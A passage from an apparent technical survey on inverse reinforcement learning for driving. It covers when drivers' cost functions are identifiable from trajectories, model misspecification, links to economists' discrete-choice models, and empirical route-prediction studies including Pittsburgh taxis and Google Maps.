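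If every state and action is reachable from every other, and the lengths of the network's loops have no common divisor above one, full rank is possible for long enough trajectories. A grid of identical city blocks does not meet the second condition because every loop has an even number of segments. If its junctions are colored like a chessboard, a driver always alternates between black and white. Adding a cost at black junctions and subtracting it at white ones changes the total cost of all trajectories of a given length by the same amount. Allowing the driver to wait for one step at a single junction breaks the alternation and makes the rewards identifiable.

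Potential shaping does not make this result ambiguous, because it applies to trajectories that end in different places and rests on the assumption that nothing after the last step matters. Trips to a known destination don't meet the first condition because they all end in the same place. Five-second clips of motorway driving do, but the second assumption fails because the driver also cares about what happens after the clip ends. If a clip ends five metres behind a braking lorry, the fitted costs have to account for the trouble that follows.

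### Scale and rationality

The maximum entropy model often includes a rationality parameter $\beta$, which measures how reliably the driver picks low-cost trajectories:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{-\beta\, c(\tau)}.$$

Only the product $\beta c$ affects the probabilities. The weight of 0.637 per minute in the three-route example could come from a driver with $\beta = 1$, or from one with $\beta = 0.1$ who assigns each minute a cost of 6.37 and chooses much more carelessly. The same ambiguity arises in models of individual actions, where $\beta$ multiplies the value of each action.

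Trajectories still determine the ratios of a driver's weights, so a left turn is still equivalent to 50 seconds, but they don't allow weights to be compared between drivers. If all of one driver's weights are twice another's, she may care twice as much about everything, or she may be more consistent. Fixing one weight at one, as Obermayer and Muckler did with control effort, sets the units but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

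Even the ratios depend on $\beta$ staying the same across situations. Suppose a commuter is half as consistent at night as in the morning, and most of the evidence about left turns comes from mornings and most about following distance from nights. A model with a single $\beta$ will underestimate the weight on following distance by roughly half relative to the weight on left turns.

### Features that move together

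At a steady 30 metres per second, a gap of 60 metres is always a gap of two seconds. Recordings made only at that speed can't distinguish a cost on metres from a cost on seconds, however many there are. Any division of the effect between the two features fits equally well, but different divisions predict different behaviour on a slower road. At 15 metres per second, the same 60 metres is a four-second gap, so a driver who cares about seconds will move closer, while one who cares about metres won't.

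Near-collinearity is less severe than exact collinearity. If two features have a correlation of 0.99 across the alternatives that drivers face, the variance of each estimated weight is about 50 times what it would be without the correlation, and the standard error is about seven times as large. More data will reduce the standard errors, but it is more efficient to record driving in which the features vary separately, such as car-following at several speeds.

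The identifiability theorem for weighted-sum rewards in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) requires the features to be linearly independent. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the features must also differ among the routes available to the driver on the same trip. Across the street segments of a hilly city, net climb is linearly independent of minutes and left turns, but every route between the same two points has the same net climb, so its weight can't be inferred from the driver's choice of route.

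### One policy and many costs

Cao and colleagues worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for a driver who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Suppose unlimited data have revealed the policy $\pi$ exactly, and the analyst also knows the discount factor $\gamma$, the rationality parameter (set to one here) and the probability of each outcome of each action. Then for *any* function $V$ that assigns a future cost to each state, there is exactly one cost function under which $\pi$ is the driver's policy and $V$ is the future cost she expects:

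$$c(s,a) = V(s) - \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, E[V(s')].$$

So the policy determines the cost function up to an arbitrary choice of $V$. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. If traffic is divided into 1,000 states with five accelerations in each, there are 5,000 costs to find. The five probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy provides only 4,000 independent numbers, which leaves the 1,000 values of $V$, one per state, undetermined.

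An action can be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. A driver who moves into the overtaking lane may like being in that lane, or may want to be past the lorry in ten seconds. Her policy reflects both motives, but setting $V$ to zero attributes everything to the first. The cost function is then $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which fits the data perfectly but adds no information beyond the policy.

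The driver who avoids the level crossing on 95% of her trips shows why this matters. Her main road takes 12 minutes and the shortcut averages 24. One cost function charges her for time, and another charges her for the turn she makes and for nothing else:

| Cost function | Main road | Shortcut | Share taking the shortcut now | Share if the railway closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.245 per minute | 2.94 | 5.88 on average | 5% | 73% |
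| Cost of the turn itself | 0.05 | 3.00 | 5% | 5% |

Once the railway closes, the shortcut always takes 8 minutes. The cost function based on time now predicts that the driver will switch to the shortcut, while the other predicts no change. Recordings from before the closure could not have distinguished the two cost functions.

Ordinary potential shaping would not cause this failure, because its extra term depends on the state the car reaches. The formula above assigns each action an average over the outcomes that were likely when the data were recorded, and that average is out of date once the same action leads somewhere else. Route planning largely avoids this, because a road segment always leads to the same junction. Even if every segment has its own cost, the potentials cancel when a road closes or the destination changes. But a learned cost for pedal and steering inputs could be wrong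 if engineers moved it from a car to a heavy van, where the same braking input produces a different speed.

### What a second setting adds

Suppose the railway is on strike for a month while the driver is being recorded. If she takes the shortcut on 73% of those days, the cost attached to the turn no longer fits. Cao and colleagues proved that two such settings can be enough in general. The driver must have the same costs in both, while either the outcomes of actions or the discount factor must differ. Equating the two expressions for her cost gives, for every state and action,

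$$V_1(s) - \gamma_1 E_1[V_1(s')] - V_2(s) + \gamma_2 E_2[V_2(s')] = \log \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)},$$

where the subscripts mark the two settings. The right-hand side is observable. In the traffic example there are 5,000 equations and only 2,000 unknown values of $V_1$ and $V_2$. If the settings differ enough, the equations determine the costs up to a constant, or else they have no solution. Having no solution is also informative, because it means that the assumption of shared costs (or another part of the model) is false. A driver might become more cautious in the rain, for example, as well as facing longer braking distances.

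Rolland and colleagues turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in setting $i$, and let $|S|$ be the number of states. Stack the rows

$$\big(\, I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a \,\big)$$

for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$. In 100 trials with randomly generated dynamics, 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.

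Real driving is less favourable because some of what a driver faces evolves regardless of what she does, such as the weather, or the speed of a lorry whose driver ignores the car behind. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes even one such variable, no number of experts makes an unrestricted reward identifiable. For example, a cost of five for every minute of rain can't influence any decision, since no decision affects the rain. The additional cost of following closely in the rain can influence decisions, because the driver controls the gap.

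Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. Cao and colleagues point out that when two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the costs. A dry road and a slightly damp one, for example, might pass the rank test but be of little use for estimating the costs.

Two drivers with the same costs but different discount factors can also provide the missing information, for example if one looks two seconds ahead and the other ten. This requires that actions influence the next state in sufficiently varied ways and that the analyst knows both discount factors. A wrong guess may go unnoticed, because it can still produce a unique reward that fits both drivers' behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two experts in which every pair of assumed discount factors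 led to a unique reward that reproduced both policies, but about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

One setting can be enough if the cost depends only on the state and not on the action. When outcomes are deterministic, Cao and colleagues also require that a chain of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the driver could reach either in one step from the same state. The recovery guarantee for adversarial IRL relies on a similar restriction. A state-only cost is better suited to penalising closeness to the kerb than hard braking, because hard braking is a property of the action.

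### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied this problem as dynamic discrete choice since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find that their standard models produce the same choice probabilities, but the fields interpret them differently. In the economists' model, a person always takes the action that is best for her, but her reward includes a random part that she can see and the analyst can't. For example, a driver who takes a slow route one day in ten may know about a parade on her usual route. Under this interpretation, the parameter that IRL researchers call rationality would measure how much of her reward the analyst can't see.

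Economists estimate preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of car owners in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the world's highest. They then computed what would happen if the government cut the tax on new cars and raised the one on fuel. Taxes on new cars had varied little, so a model that only summarised past behaviour would have had little evidence of how owners respond to changes in them.

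Most IRL work assumes that the analyst knows what the driver expects to happen next. Rawat and Rust treat these beliefs as another unknown, which makes the driver's costs much harder to identify. With 1,000 states and five actions, the beliefs consist of five million probabilities, compared with the 4,000 independent numbers in the policy. A driver who follows a lorry at a one-second gap may be happy to take a risk, or may think that lorries almost never brake hard. If he assigns a cost of 100 to an emergency stop and expects one in every 1,000 minutes, he will behave like someone who assigns it a cost of 1,000 and expects one in every 10,000. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to estimate the cost drivers assign to collisions from ordinary driving. Researchers usually avoid it by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This seems doubtful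 for rare events, since most drivers have little experience of them.

Economists often resolve the arbitrary function $V$ by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies the one missing number per state. This assumption is plausible in some applications. Rawat and Rust cite a study of readers of serialised fiction, who can always stop reading and get nothing further. A driver in the middle lane of a motorway has no comparable option. An analyst could set the cost of holding a steady speed to zero in every state, but holding a steady speed five metres behind a lorry is surely worse than doing so on an empty road. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and that the model's predictions for new circumstances may also be wrong.

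### Drivers who do not fit the model

All of these theorems assume that the model of behaviour is correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far a real person can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong. It covers the three usual models: perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy, and "Boltzmann rationality" (the action-by-action model of Ramachandran and Amir).

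Their answer depends on what counts as wrong. One of their standards requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that two rewards do so exactly when it is possible to turn one into the other by three kinds of change:

- potential shaping;
- multiplication by a positive number;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.

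A model that uses only average travel times treats a shortcut that is equally likely to take 8 or 40 minutes as equivalent to one that always takes 24. Many drivers would prefer one over the other, especially with a flight to catch, but the model cannot represent that preference.

A wrong model of behaviour is harmless only if the assumed model would produce the driver's actual policy from an equivalent reward. Assuming the wrong constant $\beta$ under Boltzmann rationality is harmless because the error only rescales the reward. If $\beta$ changes when the driver is tired, assuming a constant $\beta$ is generally harmful because no single rescaling corrects the error.

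*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer analysis, surveys the known ways people depart from the assumed behavioural models. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, which leads them to reverse their plans as the time to act approaches, and they are sensitive to risk. Researchers have built versions of IRL that account for both. Chan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate one reduces them. Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. The parallel streets that reversed the sign of the left-turn weight in the airport example were a mild case of this.

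Could an algorithm learn the driver's irrationality from the same data as her preferences? Armstrong and Mindermann analysed this in 2018 and derived several impossibility theorems. The product $\beta c$ gives a simple illustration, because

$$\beta\, c(\tau) = (-\beta)\,(-c(\tau)).$$

Inferring a driver's preferences from recorded trajectories requires an assumption, from outside the recordings, about how people's actions relate to what they want. A driver who keeps a one-second gap may like short gaps and be good at getting what he likes, like long gaps and reliably do the opposite, or have no preference and keep the gap out of habit. Anyone who knows people would reject the second explanation, but the recordings alone cannot rule it out. Choosing the simplest combination of preferences and behavioural model does not solve the problem, because a learner that does so still faces degenerate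 solutions, as Skalse and Abate summarise the result.

### When the ambiguity is harmless, and how to narrow it

If several cost functions imply the same policy, they give the same forecasts as long as the drivers and the setting stay the same, so an engineer who only needs predictions can use any of them. Skalse and Abate accept this for imitation, but not when the aim is to understand a person's preferences.

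Some predictions for new settings are also reliable. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two observed settings will produce an optimal policy in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The agent cannot affect the wind, so the reward is never identifiable. But the reward they recovered from four experts under different wind distributions led to the right policy under a new distribution. Economists have similar results. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the data.

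Restricting the form of the reward reduces the ambiguity further. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, but full identification required 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the data determined all three weights exactly. Limiting a driving cost to a short list of features helps in the same way, as long as the list is right.

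Bayesian methods represent the ambiguity instead of resolving it. They start with a prior distribution over rewards and update it using the demonstrations. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) criticise most large-scale applications of IRL, including those in autonomous driving, for producing a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty. Their method scales the Bayesian approach to larger problems, including a simulated highway and Atari games learned from raw pixels. It can also use the remaining uncertainty to choose the starting state of the next demonstration, which helps when data are scarce. But a new starting state can't reveal which function $V$ is right if the outcomes of actions stay the same. Where the data carry no information, the updated distribution reflects only the prior.

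Observing the expert in environments where actions have different outcomes can reveal more about the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), the learner chooses the environment in which the expert performs next. The algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal the most about the parts that are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is roughly proportional to $1/n$, however many environments there are. In environments outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many more demonstrations the learner sees.

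In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's rationality parameter. If that parameter is wrong, the results still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

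Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators as a natural application, since an engineer can change the road conditions easily while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Researchers using an archive of recorded trajectories can't choose the conditions. They depend on variation from rain, roadworks, new speed limits and different vehicles, which help with different problems. Recordings at several speeds distinguish costs based on distance from costs based on time, and a loaded van provides a second set of braking distances. A closed road may separate two features that usually vary together, but it can't show whether a driver dislikes driving east.

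## Evidence from recorded routes

Route choice is a relatively easy case for IRL because a given turn always leads to the same street, the map shows the options at every junction, and researchers can compare a predicted route directly with the one the driver took. The first large test used recorded taxi routes from Pittsburgh.

### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips, treating a long enough stop as the end of a trip. This rule is imprecise for taxis because a stop to let out a passenger looks much like a stop at a long red light. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then trained on a fifth of the remaining trips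 and tested on the other 7,403.

The model had 22 features. Most of them measure how many miles of a route fall into each category of road type, speed and number of lanes. The rest count how often the driver goes straight, turns left or right, or makes a hard left or right. Given the origin and destination of a test trip, each model predicted one route:

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
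|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Cheapest route under action-by-action costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

All three ways of learning costs beat the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. Maximum entropy did best, improving matched distance by 6.4 points over that assumption, but the action-by-action costs improved it by 5.4. Maximum entropy's advantage is clearer in the probability each model gave to the route the driver actually took, which was typically about 1 in 940 for maximum entropy and 1 in 2,700 for the action-by-action model. This difference matters for a system that warns drivers about trouble on streets they will probably use.

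Ziebart and colleagues expressed the learned costs in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, which gives a mile of interstate a cost of about 55 seconds. On this scale, every road segment adds 1.4 seconds, so a route with 50 more segments than another has an extra cost of 70 seconds. These numbers reflect travel time as well as any dislikes drivers have, because travel time is not one of the 22 features and the feature weights have to account for it. A mile at 25 miles per hour takes 144 seconds, so if the model assigned that mile a cost of 160 seconds, travel time would account for all but 16 of them. The 1.4 seconds per segment could also be mostly time lost at junctions.

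### Predicting turns and destinations

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues used the same recordings to predict individual turns. At 55,725 junctions where the driver had a real choice, random guessing was right 46.4% of the time. A Markov model, which predicts whatever drivers did most often after the same preceding road segments, reached 86.2%. The cost-based model reached 91.0%, and 93.2% once it included the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports.

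The cost-based model had the advantage of being given each trip's destination, so Ziebart and colleagues also gave the destination to a Markov model, as a cell in a grid over the map. The Markov model's score fell from 85.8% with a single cell, which carries no information, to 59.3% with four million cells, because hardly any past trips shared both the junction and the destination. A cost function avoids this problem because the same weights apply to every destination, including those that no recorded driver visited. This is good evidence for the compactness that makes cost functions attractive.

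Turn accuracy is an open-loop score, so it doesn't show how errors add up over a trip. A model that predicts 93.2% of turns correctly would get ten in a row right only 49% of the time if its errors were independent. When Ziebart and colleagues had the model predict whole routes, it matched 82.6% of the distance, against 72.5% for fastest-time routing. The 82.6% is not comparable to the 78.79% in the table, because this later model trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20% and also had traffic data and a separate feature for each road segment.

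If the destination is unknown, the same costs can help to infer it. Let $Z_d(s)$ be the total weight of all routes from $s$ to a destination $d$, which the backward pass computes. After the driver has gone from $A$ to $B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(d \mid \text{route so far}) \propto P(d)\,\frac{Z_d(B)}{Z_d(A)}.$$

The cost of the part already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. In the airport example, suppose the driver is equally likely to be going to the airport or to a hospital across town. She heads for the station on 90% of airport trips but only 10% of hospital trips. Seeing her head for the station therefore raises the probability that she is going to the airport from 50% to 90%.

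Ziebart and colleagues first tried using part of a route to predict which of five known destinations the driver was heading for. In one example, a cab drives west, which makes the three eastern destinations very unlikely. The costs hardly distinguish the remaining two, so the model divides the probability between them mainly according to how often drivers went to each.

Predicting the destination was much harder without a list of possible destinations. On 1,881 withheld trips, the average error was 6.7 kilometres after a tenth of the trip and 3.3 kilometres after nine tenths. Predestination, an earlier system based only on the assumption that drivers take efficient routes, had errors of 7.7 and 3.7 kilometres at those points, but was slightly more accurate after 60% of the trip. Learned preferences therefore helped most at the start. Taxi drivers are unusually hard to predict, though, because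 they visit far more places than most people do.

### Drivers who disagree

Before fitting the model, Ziebart and colleagues surveyed 21 college students who drove regularly in the city. Each student chose among marked routes on four maps, under six conditions that included rush hour, midnight and fresh snow. On the most familiar map, which had seven routes, no more than eight students favoured the same route in any condition. Only six students chose the same route in all six conditions. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that no more than two students preferred in any condition.

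The students also differed in how they felt about exploring unfamiliar areas. Nine disliked it, eight liked it and four didn't care. A single weight fitted to all of them would be close to zero, which would be accurate only for the four who didn't care.

The taxi model has this weakness because it fits one set of weights to all 25 drivers. If half the drivers always take the bridge and half always take the tunnel, the pooled model represents every driver as picking between them at random. It can still predict the fleet's traffic well, but the apparent inconsistency in its rationality parameter partly reflects differences between drivers, who may each be quite consistent.

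The taxi drivers also rated the influences on their route choices from one to five. Accidents had the highest average rating, 4.50, and weather the lowest, 3.62. Construction, time of day and sporting events all averaged between 4.2 and 4.5. These ratings are rare evidence from outside the trajectories, and they are consistent with the finding that adding traffic reports and time of day improved turn prediction. But they can't be used to check the size of any weight, because no driver stated how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid an accident.

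### The Google Maps study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, which Barnes and colleagues first posted in 2023, applies inverse reinforcement learning to a worldwide network of 200 million road segments. The data are 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips from a two-week period. The average car trip covers 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments.

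At this scale, learning a reward instead of a policy has a practical advantage. The best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a policy has to cover every combination of segment and destination, and 200 million segments make 40 quadrillion pairs. A neural network could compress the policy, but the service would have to run it at each step of each requested route. A segment's reward doesn't depend on the destination, so Google can compute it once, store it in a database, prepare shortcuts through the road network in advance, and answer each request with a fast search for the lowest-cost route.

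Training is still expensive because the maximum entropy model considers every possible route. The Google researchers developed a cheaper method, receding horizon inverse planning, which considers all the options over the next $H$ segments and only the cheapest route after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

1. Using the current costs, find the cost of the cheapest route to the destination from every segment.
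2. Starting from those values, run $H$ sweeps of the backward pass. This gives a policy that spreads probability over the ways of driving the next $H$ segments.
3. From each point on the recorded trip, follow this policy for $H$ segments and then the cheapest route to the destination. Count the expected use of each segment.
4. Count again, but make the driver's actual choice the first move from each point. Lower the cost of segments that appear more often in this second count, and raise the cost of those that appear less often.

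The method amounts to maximum margin planning when $H = 0$, the action-by-action model when $H = 1$, and maximum entropy when $H$ is unlimited. The most accurate setting was $H = 10$, on the order of a kilometre of road, and training with it was 70% faster than with the original maximum entropy method.

The researchers counted a prediction as accurate only if it matched the driver's entire route. Worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.83%, for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties on things like U-turns and unpaved roads, to 49.58%. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of about 16%. The absolute gain is just under seven percentage points, and the model still got about half of the routes wrong. Many of the wrong predictions were close, since an exact match over 100 segments is a strict test. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes (the segments they share, divided by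 all the segments that either uses) rose from 69.07% to 72.08%.

Most of that gain does not come from the new algorithm. In nine test cities, where the hand-tuned costs scored 42.7%, the researchers compared four IRL methods with four kinds of cost function:

| Cost function | Maximum margin | Action by action | Maximum entropy | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
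| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Separate cost for each segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate costs | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

In the bottom row, receding horizon planning beats maximum entropy by 0.23 percentage points. The researchers call this difference statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and for mopeds and scooters it is 0.122. They argue that these p-values are conservative because all the methods were tested on the same trips. The choice of cost function matters much more than the choice between these two methods. The best model gained 7.6 points over hand-tuned costs. A neural network that uses only the general properties of roads accounts for 3.5 of those points, and the rest requires a separate cost for each segment. These separate costs make up nearly all of the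 final model's 360 million parameters.

### A gate in Nottingham

To interpret the learned segment costs, the researchers examined places where they were largest in magnitude. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private property because it has a gate, so the existing costs steered drivers onto a long, narrow detour. But the gate is never closed, and drivers went through it. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which offset the mistaken penalty.

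The reward learned for the gate in Nottingham reflects the difference between how people drive and what the map led the model to expect, not a preference for driving through the gate over driving on an ordinary road. In Spokane, the model learned a large penalty for a stretch that the map marked as drivable but that flexible posts block, so this penalty also reflects the road rather than drivers' preferences. A case from Syracuse is less clear because the segment is closed some of the time, and the learned cost may combine drivers' past experience of closures with their wish to avoid a bad detour.

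Segment costs that correct map errors are a serious problem for anyone who interprets costs as preferences. They hardly matter for navigation, and engineers can even use very large ones to find where to check the map. The examples come from the largest segment costs in their regions, so they don't show what share of the 360 million parameters correct map errors. But much of the accuracy comes from segment costs, which can absorb anything the other features miss, such as a wrong speed limit, a pothole or a pleasant view. Segment-level costs are also ambiguous under potential shaping.

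Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn against this kind of confusion in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity choice. They recommend modelling separately what the road network permits, what travellers want, how they choose, and how sensors record the result. In their words, "A legal prohibition is not necessarily a large negative preference." A model built this way would represent the Nottingham gate as uncertainty about whether the road is open, so the learned reward would have no error to correct.

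Another problem with the Google data is that the trips come from people using the app's active navigation, many of whom presumably drove the route it suggested. To that extent, the new cost function is learned from the output of an older one. A driver who follows a suggestion shows that she finds the route acceptable, which is weaker evidence of her preferences than if she had chosen it unaided. The researchers acknowledge that the model will pick up some rewards that don't reflect what users want, but they attribute this to noisy and suboptimal routes in the data.

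In one study, researchers trained a separate model for each region and found that accuracy dropped when they applied a model outside its own region. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences, but regional differences in map data quality could produce the same pattern.

### What withheld trips can test

Both studies test models on trips withheld from training. This is a fair test of forecasting that reveals whether a model has only memorised its training routes, and it lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. But the withheld trips involve the same kinds of drivers, the same roads and the same rules as the training trips.

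The Pittsburgh cost of 1.4 seconds per segment could reflect either time lost at junctions or a dislike of complicated routes. If the city retimed its traffic lights so that cabs hardly ever had to stop, the cost would largely disappear only if it came from time lost at junctions. As with the level crossing, trips recorded before the change can't show which explanation is right.

Tran and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole field. They hold that tests on withheld trips support claims about prediction for the population and network tested, while tests on a different network or population support claims about transfer. Claims to have recovered preferences need either a real intervention, such as a new toll, or artificial data with known true costs. They find the evidence on route and activity choice strongest for network-scale planning, context-dependent rewards, and inference from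 incomplete recordings. Evidence from real interventions and from transfer between networks remains limited. They add that a toll or closure changes many drivers' behaviour at once, and so changes the congestion each of them faces. Predicting the result requires a traffic model as well as a cost function.

A match also doesn't show that a recommended route is good. The Google researchers use "route quality" to mean resemblance to the route the user drove. If a driver takes a poor route because she doesn't know of a better one, a model scores lower for recommending the better one.

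Accurate prediction does not require a cost function. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) studied 48,920 trips in Fortaleza, Brazil, using number plates read by 272 roadside sensors between 4 and 8 p.m. on a Friday. Their model is the economists' version of IRL, in which part of each driver's reward is hidden from the analyst. They prove that the maximum entropy model is a special case in which the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and future rewards are not discounted.

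They used just two features, road distance and average travel time between sensors, and tested how well the model predicted the next sensor a car would pass:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nearest sensor by distance | 20.74% |
| Nearest sensor by travel time | 58.70% |
| Random-utility IRL, all destinations equally likely | 64.52% |
| Random-utility IRL, with destination frequencies | 69.57% |
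| Markov model | 74.10% |

The Markov model outperformed the cost-based model here, unlike in Pittsburgh. It records how often cars went from each sensor to each other sensor, and nearly 49,000 trips were enough to fill in the table for only 272 sensors. Learned cost functions have the advantage when recordings are sparse relative to the number of places and destinations. The random-utility model came within five points of the Markov model using two weights instead of over 70,000 transition probabilities, which is impressive but shows only that it summarizes the data efficiently.

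After the researchers put the two features on similar scales, the weight on time was 13.67 and the weight on distance was 0.00008. They conclude that rush-hour drivers care mainly about time, which is plausible. But they ruled out negative weights in advance, and the weight on distance is almost exactly zero, the lowest value allowed. Since longer stretches usually take longer to drive, the fit might otherwise have given distance a negative weight to compensate for too large a weight on time.

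### Separate costs for every trip

Recent work tries to model individual drivers instead of an average driver. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, cite studies in which only 40% to 60% of travellers take the fastest route, even after allowing for congestion. They assume that every driver takes the route with the lowest total cost as she perceives it. Using 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul, they trained a neural network to estimate the perceived cost of each road for each trip.

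The network uses records of how the driver accelerated, braked and turned on earlier days as a substitute for knowing her age or temperament. It also receives the context of the trip, such as the departure time and the buildings near each end, and the state of traffic on all 14,769 road links. From these it produces a probability distribution for the cost of every link. A shortest-path search on costs drawn from that distribution gives the predicted route.

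Such a system is hard to train because a small change in costs usually leaves the shortest path unchanged and occasionally switches it entirely, so the path provides no useful gradient. Kim and colleagues therefore run the search twice, once with the current costs and once with costs adjusted slightly to favour the observed route, adding the same random noise to both. They use the links on which the two routes differ to determine which costs the network should raise and which it should lower. The trained system reproduced routes better than the standard route-choice models they compared it with.

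They acknowledge that infinitely many sets of costs would give the same route, so they add a penalty that keeps the perceived costs close to observed travel times. The penalty fixes the scale and keeps the costs believable. However, one route through a network of 14,769 links provides very little information about most of them. Where the trips provide little information about a link, its "perceived" cost will be close to its measured travel time because of the penalty.

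The system also assumes that drivers know the true travel times when they set off. If a driver joins a traffic jam because she doesn't know about it, the network can only fit her choice by giving the jammed road a low perceived cost. The learned costs can therefore reproduce her route accurately while misrepresenting why she took it.

### Preferences that change with experience

It is hardest to tell whether a driver's choices reflect ignorance or preference when the driver is still learning. In *DHPA*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) used GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen to study where drivers look for passengers. Drivers who started in March 2014 had raised their hourly earnings by up to 100% two years later, while average earnings across all drivers barely changed.

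Pan and colleagues divided the city into 1,158 cells and the day into five-minute intervals, and estimated each driver's weights on ten features month by month. Four of these "profile" features concern the driver's own circumstances, such as distance from home and time left in the shift. The other six, which they call "habit" features, include the number of pickups in an area, the length of trips that start there and the distance to the railway station. From drivers who were among the 3,000 top earners in both July and December 2016, they selected three groups of 200:

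- The drivers whose earnings rose most had stable weights for the first few months. By November and December, their weights on pickups and traffic conditions had changed significantly, even after a correction for multiple tests. Their weights on the profile features stayed the same.
- The drivers whose earnings stayed level showed no significant changes.
- The drivers whose earnings fell most changed many of their weights, often in one direction one month and the other direction later.

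The pattern fits the idea that successful drivers adjust their habits but keep their personal constraints. However, Pan and colleagues define a driver's knowledge as a set of preferences, so their method can't distinguish learning where passengers are from coming to like those places. If a driver who wants only to earn as much as possible discovers that the station is busy at 8 a.m., she will start going there, and her weights on the features will change even though her goal is the same.

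Pan and colleagues studied only top earners because IRL assumes near-optimal behaviour, but a driver whose earnings were still rising was presumably not behaving optimally at the start. They also grouped the drivers by change in earnings, so some in the first and third groups may just have had a lucky or unlucky month.

The direction of the changes is also puzzling. In the improving group, 62% of drivers reduced their weight on areas with many pickups, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the time wasted in crowded districts. Most of the same drivers increased their weight on the traffic feature. If higher values of that feature mean slower traffic, as its definition suggests, these drivers were avoiding crowded districts and seeking out congestion. More likely, pickups and congestion occur in the same places, so the method can lower one weight and raise the other with little effect on the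 predicted behaviour.

An experiment could separate drivers' knowledge from their preferences more directly. If new drivers received a live map of passenger demand and their weights soon resembled those of experienced drivers, most of the difference between the two groups would have come from knowledge.

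## Evidence from recorded vehicle motion

On a road network, the backward pass can sum over every route because routes meet at the same junctions. There is no such shortcut for summing over trajectories of steering and speed. A five-second trajectory sampled ten times a second contains 50 accelerations and 50 steering angles, so the partition function becomes an integral over 100 dimensions. Even if each control could take only ten values, there would be $10^{100}$ trajectories. A grid of states would also be too large, because the state includes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. With 12 such quantities at 20 levels each, the grid has about four quadrillion cells.

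### Replacing the integral

Researchers replace the integral with something they can compute:

- Levine and Koltun's method, from 2012, treats the cost as quadratic around the recorded trajectory. The partition function then becomes a Gaussian integral with a known solution. This assumes that the driver's trajectory was at least locally optimal, and it ignores very different alternatives, such as overtaking instead of following.
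- Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard's method, from 2015, finds the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights and uses its features as the model's expected features. Every change in the weights requires a new optimisation for every recorded clip.
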